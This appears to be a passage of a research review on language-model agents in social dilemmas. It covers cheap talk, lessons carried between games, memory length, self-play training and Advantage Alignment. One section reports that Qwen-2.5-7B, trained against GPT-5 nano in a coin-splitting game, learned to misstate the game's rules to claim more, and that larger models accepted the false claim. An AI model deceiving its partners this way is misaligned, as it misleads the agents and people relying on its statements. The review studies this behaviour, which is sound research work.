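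The neutral-lesson result also reveals a problem with the cooperation rate. Madmoun and Lahlou report a rate of 0% alongside the payoff of 251.1, but players who contribute nothing cannot average more than 200. With a multiplier of 1.6, an average of 251.1 requires contributions of at least 8.5 tokens per round, and more if anyone punished. The rate must therefore measure something stricter than whether agents contributed, such as the share of rounds in which every agent contributed all its tokens, so payoffs are the safer guide to what happened in this experiment.

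### One word instead of a curriculum

Madmoun and Lahlou compared the curriculum with a much simpler intervention, in which each agent broadcasts one word to the group before choosing its move. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because sending one neither reduces an agent's payoff nor commits it to a move. In the four-player stag hunt, four different models never cooperated without messages but often did with them. They quickly settled on a signal, and 73% of the messages in rounds where they cooperated were the word "stag". Words such as "together" worked less well, probably because they do not name an action.

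The abstract in the conference proceedings gives a cooperation rate of 48.3%, but a later version of the paper posted online gives 96.7%. The first figure is half the second, and 29 out of 60 and 29 out of 30 would produce these percentages. One calculation may have counted twice as many decisions as the other, for instance by including the message phase, but this is a guess.

A follow-up with one author in common makes the higher figure, 96.7%, more plausible. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used the same four models, the same payoffs and nearly the same prompts, though at a temperature of 0. In 20 trials of five rounds, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds (margin of error 64% to 90%), and 89% of individual choices were for stag (81% to 97%). The lower figure, 48.3%, is below both ranges, while 96.7% is just inside the range for individual choices. El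 Mir and colleagues also cite the higher figure. They did not test the game without messages, so the 0% result comes only from the original experiment.

The 0% cooperation rate also depends on mixing models. When some agents came from the same model family, Madmoun and Lahlou measured 52.2% cooperation without any messages. Models with similar training may make similar guesses about one another.

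A one-word message can help players cooperate so much in the stag hunt because nobody has a reason to lie. A player who hunts hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, and gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. An agent that announces "stag" therefore probably means it, and hunting stag is the better choice for the others if they believe each partner is more than about 67% likely to follow through. In the public goods game, a free-rider earns 0.4 tokens from every token somebody else contributes. Promising to contribute and then keeping the tokens is profitable, so players have little reason to believe each other's promises.

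The results in the public goods game were accordingly mixed. At the multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs. This would be impossible without punishment, because every extra token contributed raises the group's total by 0.6. Either the extra contributions came with extra punishment or the contribution and payoff figures do not cover the same rounds. If average contributions rise by one token per round, the gain is canceled when each player spends just 0.15 more tokens on punishment.

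Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a multiplier of 4 with three OpenAI models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. Messages raised the cooperation rate from 0% to 100% and the average payoff from 192.1 to 480. With four players and a multiplier of 4, each token an agent contributes returns exactly one token to that agent, so free-riding has no advantage and the game is no longer a social dilemma. Madmoun and Lahlou present the result as evidence that social dilemmas remain hard for leading models unless they can communicate, but the messages actually helped the agents solve a coordination problem, as in the stag hunt.

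Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that communication may be more reliable than experience for coordination problems. This is likely, but their experiments do not compare the two directly. They tested the curriculum on the public goods game with punishment, but not on the stag hunt, where messages did best. At the multiplier the curriculum used, messages lowered payoffs too.

### Round counts and rules that do not match

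An average payoff of exactly 480 tokens with 100% cooperation fits six rounds rather than ten. At a multiplier of 4, full contribution earns each player 80 tokens per round, which would total 800 over ten rounds. If the groups without messages also played six rounds, they must have contributed at least 4 tokens per round to earn 192.1, which would be another case of a 0% cooperation rate with contributions above zero.

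The main experiment cannot have had six rounds. At a multiplier of 1.6, a six-round game yields at most 192 tokens, less than the control group's average. The ten rounds given in the rules are consistent with every payoff in the main comparison, so the calculations about punishment still hold.

The length of the short public goods game is less certain. Madmoun and Lahlou give it three rounds in the rules and six in the published lesson. The stag hunt has three rounds in the rules but ten in the no-message prompt given to agents. These differences matter more than they would in most experiments because the lessons were about the number of rounds. An agent that expects ten rounds has much more reason to build trust early than one that expects three.

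The prompt for the four-player prisoner's dilemma misstated the payoffs. The scoring rule gives a defector one extra point for each other player who defects, so each player gets 3 points if everyone defects. The prompt instead listed a flat bonus of one point for defecting, and a payoff of 1 if everyone defects. Defecting is the better move for each player under either version, so the error probably did not change the outcome much. If anything, it should have made the agents more willing to cooperate, since it made mutual defection look worse than it was.

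### Which parts have held up

Follow-up work in 2026 has examined parts of this design without repeating the curriculum. The most relevant results from El Mir and colleagues are about how the same four models respond to betrayal. In one condition, a program replaced one player in the stag hunt and always announced "stag" but hunted hare. In round one, 98% of the other agents trusted it and hunted stag, but only 43% hunted stag in round two.

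The average obscures a large difference between models. After the first defection, Mixtral hunted hare for the rest of the game in all 13 of its trials, and DeepSeek did so in all 19. Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. Qwen and Llama scored 0.45 points per round, compared with 2.42 for Mixtral and DeepSeek. Switching permanently to hare was the correct choice in this game because a group with a permanent defector can never catch the stag.

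Mixtral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama were also the four players in the curriculum. Opus gave them all the same lessons, based on the behaviour of the whole group. If Mixtral's quick reaction started a collapse in an early game, Opus could have turned that collapse into advice for Qwen, which might otherwise have kept cooperating. Payoffs for each model in each condition would show whether the patient models lost most.

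El Mir and colleagues also show how strongly these models respond to a prompt's wording. In one test, each agent received messages only from its two neighbours. All four agents hunted stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this restriction, and in 100% when it left out both the restriction and the number of players. El Mir and colleagues attribute the collapse to agents worrying about what the hidden player might intend. But the longer prompt also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked whether it was safe to cooperate, and that question alone might have discouraged them. Either way, a few sentences of framing reversed the agents' behaviour even though they had the same information about the other players, which makes it easier to believe that three pessimistic lessons could reduce a group's payoff by a quarter.

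### Starting with a game that goes well

All three early games in the full curriculum reward defection and end quickly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about curricula in general, because it did not test a sequence that began with successful cooperation. Using the existing materials, agents could have played the stag hunt with messages first, received a lesson about why it worked, and then moved on to the public goods game. Researchers have tried a similar order with people, starting with a coordination game.

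The nearest test with language models gave a discouraging result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, had groups of ten agents play ten rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 3. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Some groups included one or two simple programs that always contributed everything they had. Without these programs, agents initially contributed about 55% of their wealth, and the share fell by about 3 percentage points per round in the baseline of the statistical analysis. Including one of the programs stopped the decline, and including two produced a slight rise.

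Hu and colleagues then had each agent play a single round with nine strangers and no generous programs. Each agent carried over only its latest summary of its own beliefs. Agents that had played alongside generous partners did not contribute significantly more than agents that had not.

This was a harder test than a cooperative curriculum would face. In a single round, an agent has no future cooperation to protect, so even one that had learned to value long-term trust would have little reason to contribute. The generous programs were also easy to exploit because they kept giving no matter what the others did. Agents in groups with these programs contributed less, relative to what they expected from others, than agents in groups without them. They may have learned that someone else will contribute. Agents would learn a different lesson from a stag hunt, where nobody gains unless everyone takes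 part.

The results may also depend on who writes the lessons. Opus wrote all the strategic lessons from summaries of games that had mostly ended in defection, and Madmoun and Lahlou did not test lessons written by people. A person who knew that the target game had ten rounds and a punishment phase might have told agents to contribute from the start, punish only the lowest contributor and never punish in the last round. If agents followed that advice and still ended below 200 tokens, the problem would be with the agents or the game rather than the lessons.

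The experiment also does not seriously test the effect of increasing group size. No group had more than four players, and the target game had no more players than the two stages before it. The only increase, from two players to four, came with a new lesson and was followed by two rule changes, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect on the final payoff.

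## When do written lessons from one game help in the next?

Written lessons lowered payoffs in Madmoun and Lahlou's curriculum, but in other experiments from 2026 they roughly doubled how often language models won. Whether a lesson helps seems to depend on how closely the next game resembles the last one and whether the agent knows why the earlier advice worked.

### How a lesson reaches the next game

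Most systems that use written lessons run the same loop:

1. The agent plays a game, and a program records the moves and the result.
2. A language model reads the record and writes a short lesson.
3. The program stores the lesson, sometimes merging it with older ones.
4. Before the next game, the program retrieves the stored lessons that look most relevant.
5. It places them in the agent's prompt.

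The loop goes back to two earlier methods. In Reflexion (2023), by Noah Shinn and others, an agent writes down what went wrong in one attempt and reads its notes before trying again. ExpeL (2024), by Andrew Zhao and others, carries experience to new tasks by extracting general insights from many past attempts and retrieving similar ones as examples. Madmoun and Lahlou left out the retrieval step, so every lesson went into every later prompt whether or not it suited the game.

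### Lessons from self-play

In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the loop to improve play in five two-player text games. For each game, they started with eight versions of the prompt. Each version played 50 games against the same model with its default prompt. The program kept the best versions, wrote new ones to replace the rest, and repeated this for five rounds, or 2,000 games in total. It ranked the versions by estimated skill minus the uncertainty of the estimate, so that a version with three lucky wins would not rank first.

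After each round of games, the model read some of the finished games and wrote insights for a shared memory bank. The program merged similar insights and deleted any two that contradicted each other. Three-quarters of the prompts in the next round included a sample from the bank. Deleting contradictions makes sense when all the insights come from one game, but in a curriculum it could remove useful advice, because "cooperate at first" may be right in a ten-round game and wrong in a one-round game.

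The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, beat three other models. The middle column gives the best result from three fixed prompts: the default and two that asked the model to reason before moving.

| Game | Default prompt | Best fixed prompt | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Negotiation (trading resources) | 31.3% | 31.3% | 54.9% |
| Two Dollar (dividing $2) | 32.2% | 32.2% | 52.4% |
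| Kuhn Poker (three-card poker) | 39.1% | 51.7% | 55.6% |
| Briscola (Italian card game) | 0.3% | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Simple Tak (connecting tiles) | 21.4% | 24.8% | 41.8% |

The average win rate rose from 25.1% with the default prompt to 49.5% with MEMO. Using the best fixed prompt for each game gives an average of 37.0%, which is about half of this gain. In the two card games, asking the model to reason brought most or all of the improvement. MEMO helped most in the negotiation games, where the model could learn things that were not in the rules. In Simple Negotiation, for example, the model learned that its opponent valued the resources differently.

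The memory bank accounts for only part of MEMO's gain. In tests on three of the games, removing the bank lowered the average win rate from 50.2% to 41.6%, still above the 23.8% achieved with the default prompt. The rest of the gain came from selecting among prompts and replaying rare positions.

Xie and colleagues also moved the finished prompt and memory bank from one game to another. Over the 20 possible pairs, the win rate rose by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 points in the game the lessons came from. Some of the largest gains were between games with little in common. Lessons from the Two Dollar game, which is about dividing money, raised the win rate in Simple Tak, which is about connecting tiles, by 26.4 points, while Simple Tak's own lessons raised it by only 9.3. The model had probably picked up general habits that were useful in both games. One prompt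 learned from poker included reminders to put pressure on the opponent and to format moves correctly. The largest loss, 7.1 points from Briscola to Simple Tak, could be due to chance, since each win rate came from only 50 matches.

Lessons can also hurt a model that already plays well. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini's lessons to two other models and tested them on three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had won about 32% of its games, improved in all three. Grok 4 Fast, which had won about 44%, gained 23.3 points in the Two Dollar game but lost 8.0 in Briscola and 6.0 in Kuhn Poker, where it had already been doing well. Xie and colleagues conclude that borrowed advice can displace a model's own better strategy. This is plausible, but the losses are small enough that they could also be due to chance.

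All five games end in a win, a loss or a draw, so the lessons are about beating an opponent. The results do not show whether lessons can help agents cooperate.

### More history, less cooperation

The closest evidence on social dilemmas comes from an experiment that used raw records of play rather than written lessons. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, all well behind the current best. Two or three copies of the same model played up to 500 rounds of a social dilemma. Each agent could see a fixed number of past rounds, from none to 80. The researchers instructed the agents to seek high long-term reward and told them there was a high chance, such as 99%, of another round with the same players, so the agents had good reason to protect cooperation.

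Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, Liu and colleagues used the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, each player gains by claiming slightly less money than the other. In the trust game, a player who trusts the other can do better or be exploited. The table shows cooperation rates averaged over the seven models.

| Game | No past rounds | 2 past rounds | 80 past rounds | Largest fall for one model, from 2 to 80 |
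|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% | 98% | 87% | GPT-OSS-20B, 92% to 21% |
| Public goods game | 14% | 78% | 51% | GPT-OSS-120B, 75% to 4% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31% | 74% | 39% | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 89% to 8% |
| Trust game | 4% | 58% | 23% | GPT-OSS-120B, 93% to 7% |

Cooperation was lowest without any history, because an agent that cannot see the last round cannot reward or punish what happened in it. A short history improved cooperation greatly, and a long one undid part of that gain. Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as harmed by longer memory, and 10 as remaining highly cooperative. The harm varied widely, and the 18 include Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 38% to 35%.

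They also counted words in the agents' written reasoning. With longer histories, the agents did not use many more words about betrayal or risk, but they used fewer about trust and sustaining cooperation (57% fewer for GPT-OSS-20B). In the combinations that stayed cooperative, the agents wrote more about the future. This is consistent with agents ceasing to plan for mutual benefit rather than becoming more suspicious. But the causation could run the other way, since an agent in a group that has stopped cooperating has less cooperation to write about.

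To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In the trust game, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the prompt's length was not the main problem. This does not show that the agents had misread the real record, because it is reasonable to trust a partner with a long history of cooperation.

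Asking agents to reason before they moved often led to worse results. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of its trust-game moves when it wrote out its reasoning and in all of them when it did not. Liu and colleagues chose the worst game for each model in this comparison, and reasoning sometimes helped in other cases. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B's groups earned more with reasoning at nearly every history length.

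They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, which raised its cooperation in all four games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

A written lesson could avoid the problem with long records by leaving out old retaliation, or worsen it by keeping only the collapse, as the lessons in the public goods curriculum did. In Liu and colleagues' mixed groups, even one player with a long memory lowered the group's earnings, so a pessimistic lesson might hurt the group even if only one agent receives it.

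### The same rule behind a new surface

A curriculum also needs agents to recognise an old rule in a new game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each game has a single player, so the results concern learning rules rather than dealing with other agents.

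In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts can change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues measured how many points per attempt an agent's score rose over ten attempts, both when these details changed and when the situation was exactly the same every time. Scores are scaled so that 100 is a reference score for each game.

| Model, all with the same agent software | Same situation each time | Changing situation |
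|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |

All the models in the table still improved when the situation changed, but Sonnet 5's learning speed fell by more than half and Opus 5's by only about a seventh. A slower rise does not prove a model failed to learn the rule, because a model can improve faster in an unchanging game by also memorising the right moves.

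The game logs give better evidence. In one game, the player serves dishes to a king with hidden tastes. GPT-5 Mini and Opus 5 both carried something over from earlier attempts. GPT-5 Mini wrote itself a note to keep choosing the same position on the menu, without working out why a dish succeeded. It chose that position at every banquet in three of its first five attempts, although the dishes there changed and the king rejected some of them. Opus 5 compared accepted and rejected dishes to work out which features the king wanted, then looked for those features on each new menu. It repeatedly scored 100.

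A lesson can also be broader than its evidence supports. In a game about making gems, an agent tried one combination of advanced ingredients, which failed. Its updated prompt then ruled out all combinations of that kind, including one that would have worked. Its score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791 for the last three of its five attempts. The advice to defect from round one likewise came from a single short game.

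### Procedures, principles and raw records

Outside games, researchers have compared different kinds of lessons more directly, mostly with single agents that write code or carry out simulated tasks. Detailed procedures are the riskiest kind because an agent can follow them step by step, which is very useful if the new task has the same goal but harmful if it has the opposite goal.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STRATA*, studied how the wrong procedure gets into a prompt. Their system scores the match between a new task and a stored experience as

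score = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × purpose + 0.30 × labels + 0.05 × shared words.

The first two terms compare the meaning of the texts, and the third compares labels for the application, action and object. Suppose the new task is to cool tin and the stored procedure is for heating it. The texts are very similar, say 0.9 on both meaning scores. The labels "cool, tin" and "heat, tin" share one of three distinct items, which gives 0.33. The total is at least 0.36 + 0.225 + 0.10, or about 0.69, far above the system's minimum of 0.35, so the agent would receive instructions for heating the tin.

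To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues link experiences with opposite actions and add a warning not to confuse them. On 23 simulated science tasks, their system scored 96.7 with the warnings and 78.7 without them, while the same model with no memory scored 80.6. Scores from so few tasks are noisy, but the warnings also raised the score on 134 household tasks from 89.5 to 98.6. They rely on a hand-written list of opposites, such as "heat" and "cool", which a designer would need to extend for games. Zhu and colleagues also judge abstract advice to be safer than procedures but weaker.

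Abstract lessons worked better when the tasks varied more. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming tasks. GPT-5 Mini solved 52.3% of tasks without memories, 53.4% with raw records of commands and results, and 56.0% with general insights. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as testing a change before submitting it, and only 5.5% came from specific algorithms. This resembles the transfer between unrelated games in MEMO.

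Whether a full record or only a lesson works better also seems to depend on how much the task changes. In the Learn2Play games, where agents replayed the same game, Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 with full records and 40.4 with Reflexion's lessons, while Opus 5 did about equally well with either. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested moving experience between different research and engineering tasks, and all three models did better with extracted lessons than with access to the old files. A full record lets an agent correct a wrong conclusion about the same game, but many of the record's details no longer apply in a different game.

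Even extracted lessons did not reliably help in that experiment. They raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because they emphasised checking results and undoing mistakes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell by 0.017. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds storing results for reuse, a method that had worked before, although nearly every input was new.

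Models also tend to do better with their own lessons. GLM-5.2 lost its gains when it received lessons from LongCat-2.0, and LongCat did not benefit from GLM's. Kim and colleagues found a milder effect. GPT-5 Mini solved 54.3% of tasks per attempt with its own memories, 51.8% and 52.8% with memories from two other models, and 51.5% with no memories. The lessons in Madmoun and Lahlou's curriculum may have been less useful because another model wrote them.

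### Rewriting "defect from round one"

These results support two conditions for a useful lesson. It should explain why a move worked and when that reason applies, and a person or a program should check it against the new rules before the agent relies on it. The evidence for the first condition is better. Kim and colleagues tried something close to the second by having a model rewrite memories to suit each new task. Agents then solved 60.8% of tasks on three benchmarks, more than without memory (58.4%) but less than with the original memories (63.0%). The researchers suspect that it is hard to foresee at the start of a long coding task what knowledge the agent will need. A check should be easier in a small game, where the number of rounds and the possible moves are known in advance.

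The advice to defect from round one can serve as an example. A conditional version might read:

> In one three-round game without punishment, all four players cooperated at first and defected in round three, when nobody could respond. Defecting from the start would not have earned more. A player can expect defection in the last round of a similar game. If the new game has more rounds or allows punishment, this result does not show which opening move is best, and the player would need to work that out from the new rules.

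This illustration has not been tested as a remedy. The original lessons already named such conditions, but that did not prevent the harm, so naming them may not be enough. The new version adds the reason for the defection, a note that the evidence comes from a single game, and instructions for when the conditions do not hold.

An agent could ignore these instructions too. Zhu and colleagues' system retrieved the right warning in all three tasks they had designed as traps, but success still depended on whether the model followed it. A program could make the check instead. It would store with each lesson the number of rounds and whether the game had punishment, then leave out any lesson that does not match the new game. In Madmoun and Lahlou's ten-round target game with punishment, this filter would have removed all three lessons, leaving the agents with the same prompts as the control group.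 That would have prevented the harm, but the agents would also have gained nothing from the three earlier games.

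## What carries over when language models are trained on games?

Training a language model on games changes its weights, so the effects carry over into everything the model does afterwards. They can't simply be deleted before the next game, as a lesson in a prompt can. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the weights as slower but more stable, and changes to prompts and memory as faster and easier to reverse.

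Training on games can change how well a model reasons and how willing it is to cooperate. These two changes are easy to confuse because both can raise scores in a cooperative game. But a model that gets better at reading its partner can use that skill to help the partner or to cheat.

### From a win to a change in the weights

In self-play, the model plays a whole game against a copy of itself and writes out its reasoning and its move on every turn. The rules then give each player a score. If the score is better than expected, training makes everything that player wrote slightly more likely in future, and if it is worse, slightly less likely. In the simplest version, the change in the weights is proportional to

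A × ∇ log π(y | s), with A = R − b.

Here y is the text the model wrote in situation s, and ∇ log π(y | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that text more likely. R is the final score, b is the expected score, and A = R − b is the advantage. Every sentence from a winning game is reinforced equally, including the pointless ones, because the update contains no information about why the game was won. It takes many games for the useful sentences to be reinforced more than the pointless ones.

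In self-play, one seat may be better than the other, so the expected score should be estimated separately for each. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this by keeping a running average for each seat in each game. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, with 1 point for a win. A win then has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without these averages, the model gets as much credit for sitting in the better seat as for playing well. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

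### Does practice at games improve reasoning?

SPIRAL trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation, all two-player games, choosing one at random for each episode rather than staging them. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training. After training only on games, its average on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same base model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average to only 39.7%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, about one point less than training on all three games.

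Some of this gain probably came from learning to give usable answers. Before training, the model won tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker less often than a player making random moves. Its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games rose from 18.7% to 59.5% after training, but an instruction-tuned model that Liu and colleagues include for comparison won 57.6%. Models that already had instruction or reasoning training also gained much less on the benchmarks (2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1).

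In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-4B, which can already reason, and added a cooperative game, Hanabi. Hanabi players cannot see their own cards and must rely on each other's hints, and each correctly played card earns the team a point. The researchers trained three specialists, one each on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, and a generalist on all three games at once, so no model learned the games in sequence.

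They then tested the models on a harder game similar to each original: Connect Four, a larger poker game called Leduc Hold'em, and a bigger version of Hanabi. The generalist improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% in the bigger Hanabi. The tic-tac-toe specialist scored 29.75 in the bigger Hanabi, compared with 33.93 for the Hanabi specialist. Most of what a model needs for this cooperative game can therefore come from a purely competitive one, which makes sense if the game mainly requires planning ahead.

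Yuan and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, in two existing multi-agent systems. In Multi-Agent Debate (MAD), agents argue opposite sides before a judge, and in AutoGen, they solve a problem together. The table gives average scores over seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Alone | In debate (MAD) | In joint work (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no game training | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
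| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| MARSHAL, tic-tac-toe only | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| MARSHAL, Kuhn Poker only | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| MARSHAL, small Hanabi only | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| MARSHAL, all three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

The generalist scored highest in both systems, beating the untrained model by 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in joint work. Some of the larger gains on single benchmarks reflect only a few more correct answers. The 10-point gain on AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, represents three more correct answers, and the 7.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, represents 15.

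Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games for joint work. The debate scores fit this, though the differences are small. In AutoGen, however, the poker specialist did exactly as well as the Hanabi specialist, which doesn't fit the conclusion. Their error analysis is better evidence that the training improved how the model works with others. In debate on GPQA-Diamond, failures such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting off the task fell by 11.5%, compared with about 7% for formatting errors and similar faults.

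Yuan and colleagues came close to testing a curriculum in one of their controls, which compared self-play, where the opponent improves with the model, with training against a fixed expert. The tic-tac-toe specialist trained against the expert got better at tic-tac-toe but worse at Connect Four, and its score in the bigger Hanabi dropped from 29.75 to 12.22. The poker specialist scored zero in all five other games, including the other poker game. Scoring zero in every one looks more like a failure to produce legal moves than poor strategy, so the result may exaggerate the value of a gradually improving opponent. Liu and colleagues found a milder effect. Their model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent learned to beat it 62.5% of the time but gained less on the reasoning benchmarks than a self-play model did.

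### One game or three

Whether several games teach more than one is a question about variety, and Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tested it with SPIRAL's three games and the same base model. They changed the reward so that it depends on how a model reasons as well as whether it wins. GPT-4 reads a game and gives a score φ, from 0 to 1, for how general the reasoning is, and a score ψ, from −1 to 1, for whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. The advantage becomes

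A_new = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

A win with an advantage of 0.6, fairly general reasoning (φ = 0.5) and good development (ψ = 1) counts as 0.5. Oddly, the formula gives general reasoning the full penalty for a loss with an advantage of −1, but gives no penalty to reasoning full of rules of thumb for that one game.

Training on all three games gave the best result on six of nine benchmarks, counting one where every version tied. It averaged 47.2% across the nine, compared with 45.9% for poker alone, the best single game. About four-fifths of that gap comes from three questions, two on AIME and one on a similar contest with 40 problems. Training on a variety of games may help, but this is weak evidence for it.

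Comparing the papers also shows how much such scores depend on the testing procedure. On that 40-problem contest, Liu and colleagues report 61.6% for their three-game model. Feng and colleagues retrained it with the published code and measured 45%, below the 50% they measured for the base model. The 16.6-point gap between the two groups' results for the three-game model is larger than nearly all the gains under discussion.

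Feng and colleagues also mixed their games. They mention curricula that combine skills across games as future work. Their results, like those of SPIRAL and MARSHAL, provide no evidence on whether a particular order would be better than a mixture.

### Ordinary training teaches defection

You can't use Hanabi or competitive games to measure whether a model has become more willing to cooperate, because Hanabi players share every point and players in a competitive game have nothing to cooperate on. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead trained each model to maximize its own reward in two-player social dilemmas.

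One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect). The moves were called A and B so that the models would not recognise the game. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all began by earning more than the mutual-defection payoff and drifted down to it.

In the other two games, players divide items that they value differently. Suppose ten coins are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other, and that chance decides the roles in each round. Both players name the number of coins they want, and if they ask for too many, the rule divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The average payoffs per round are then:

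| | Partner asks for coins only when they are worth more to it | Partner always asks for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Player asks only when they are worth more to it | 50 each | Player 25, partner 52.5 |
| Player always asks for all ten | Player 52.5, partner 25 | 27.5 each |

Asking for everything gains a player only 2.5 points per round, whatever the partner does, and lowers the partner's score by 25. Ordinary training still led the models to do it. In Trust-and-Split, the version with messages, the players' private rock-paper-scissors hands determine who values the coins more. Trained models told each other their hands honestly but then both demanded all the coins, so they had learned to communicate but not to use the information for mutual benefit.

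A trained model could also exploit a stronger one. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a fixed GPT-5 nano in Trust-and-Split. After about 150 training steps, Qwen began to outscore GPT-5 nano, and its lead kept growing. In some rounds, Qwen misstated which hand beats which and claimed the larger share, and GPT-5 nano accepted. The researchers ran this test only once because of its cost, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, was deceived in the same way.

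A model trained on a social dilemma early in a curriculum could therefore carry an always-defect policy into the next stage, much as models in Madmoun and Lahlou's curriculum carried over pessimistic lessons.

### How Advantage Alignment restores reciprocity

Advantage Alignment is a method from earlier work with small networks, which Piche and colleagues adapted to language models. It changes the credit an agent gets for a move so that the credit also depends on what the move does for the partner, and on how the partner has treated the agent so far. For agent 1 at round t, the credit is

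C_t = A¹_t + βγ × A²_t × Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹_k.

A¹_t and A²_t are the two agents' advantages in round t, meaning how much better each agent did from that round on than in comparable games. The sum covers agent 1's earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting more. The number β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

The prisoner's dilemma uses β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's only earlier round went well, with an advantage of +2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43. The total credit is 1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier round went badly, with an advantage of −2, the extra term is −2.43 and the total is −3.43, so training makes cooperation less likely. An agent trained this way learns to be good to partners after things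 have gone well and to retaliate after they have gone badly.

The trained models did roughly that. In the prisoner's dilemma they played tit-for-tat, cooperating with cooperators and losing only the first round to a player who always defects. In Trust-and-Split a trained agent answered a greedy demand with one of its own, then went back to cooperating when its partner did. When Piche and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a new model against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new model could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

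Rewarding each agent for the total of both payoffs did not achieve this. The agents cooperated perfectly with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them. The method also trained each agent against stored earlier versions of itself, but that alone was not enough, since the agents went back to defecting when β was set to zero.

The method is not fully reliable. Most of the eight training runs succeeded in each game, but in both splitting games two of the eight ended in persistent defection. The strength of the extra term, β, also has to be right. If β is too small, the method works like ordinary training. If it is too large, agents can earn credit by making their own results worse, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Training also requires the partner's rewards, which a rival company would be unlikely to provide, though the finished model does not need them.

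Piche and colleagues trained models separately on each of the three games, so their results do not show whether tit-for-tat learned in the prisoner's dilemma would carry over to dividing coins. A curriculum would depend on that kind of transfer.

### Moral rewards and transfer to other games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this kind of transfer in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They added moral rewards to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some of these rewards depend on the action itself, following deontological ethics, and others depend on its consequences, following utilitarianism. In their game, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the reward is the players' combined payoff, cooperating brings 6 instead of 4 when the partner cooperates, and 4 instead of 2 when the partner defects. The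 model then has no incentive to defect and is in effect training on a shared-reward game.

Certain strategies learned this way carried over to several other two-player games with a payoff table. Tennant and colleagues also trained an agent to be selfish and then switched to moral rewards, which made it unlearn the selfish strategy. This was staged training, although the game stayed the same and only the reward changed. The result suggests that later training can reverse the effects of a bad early stage.

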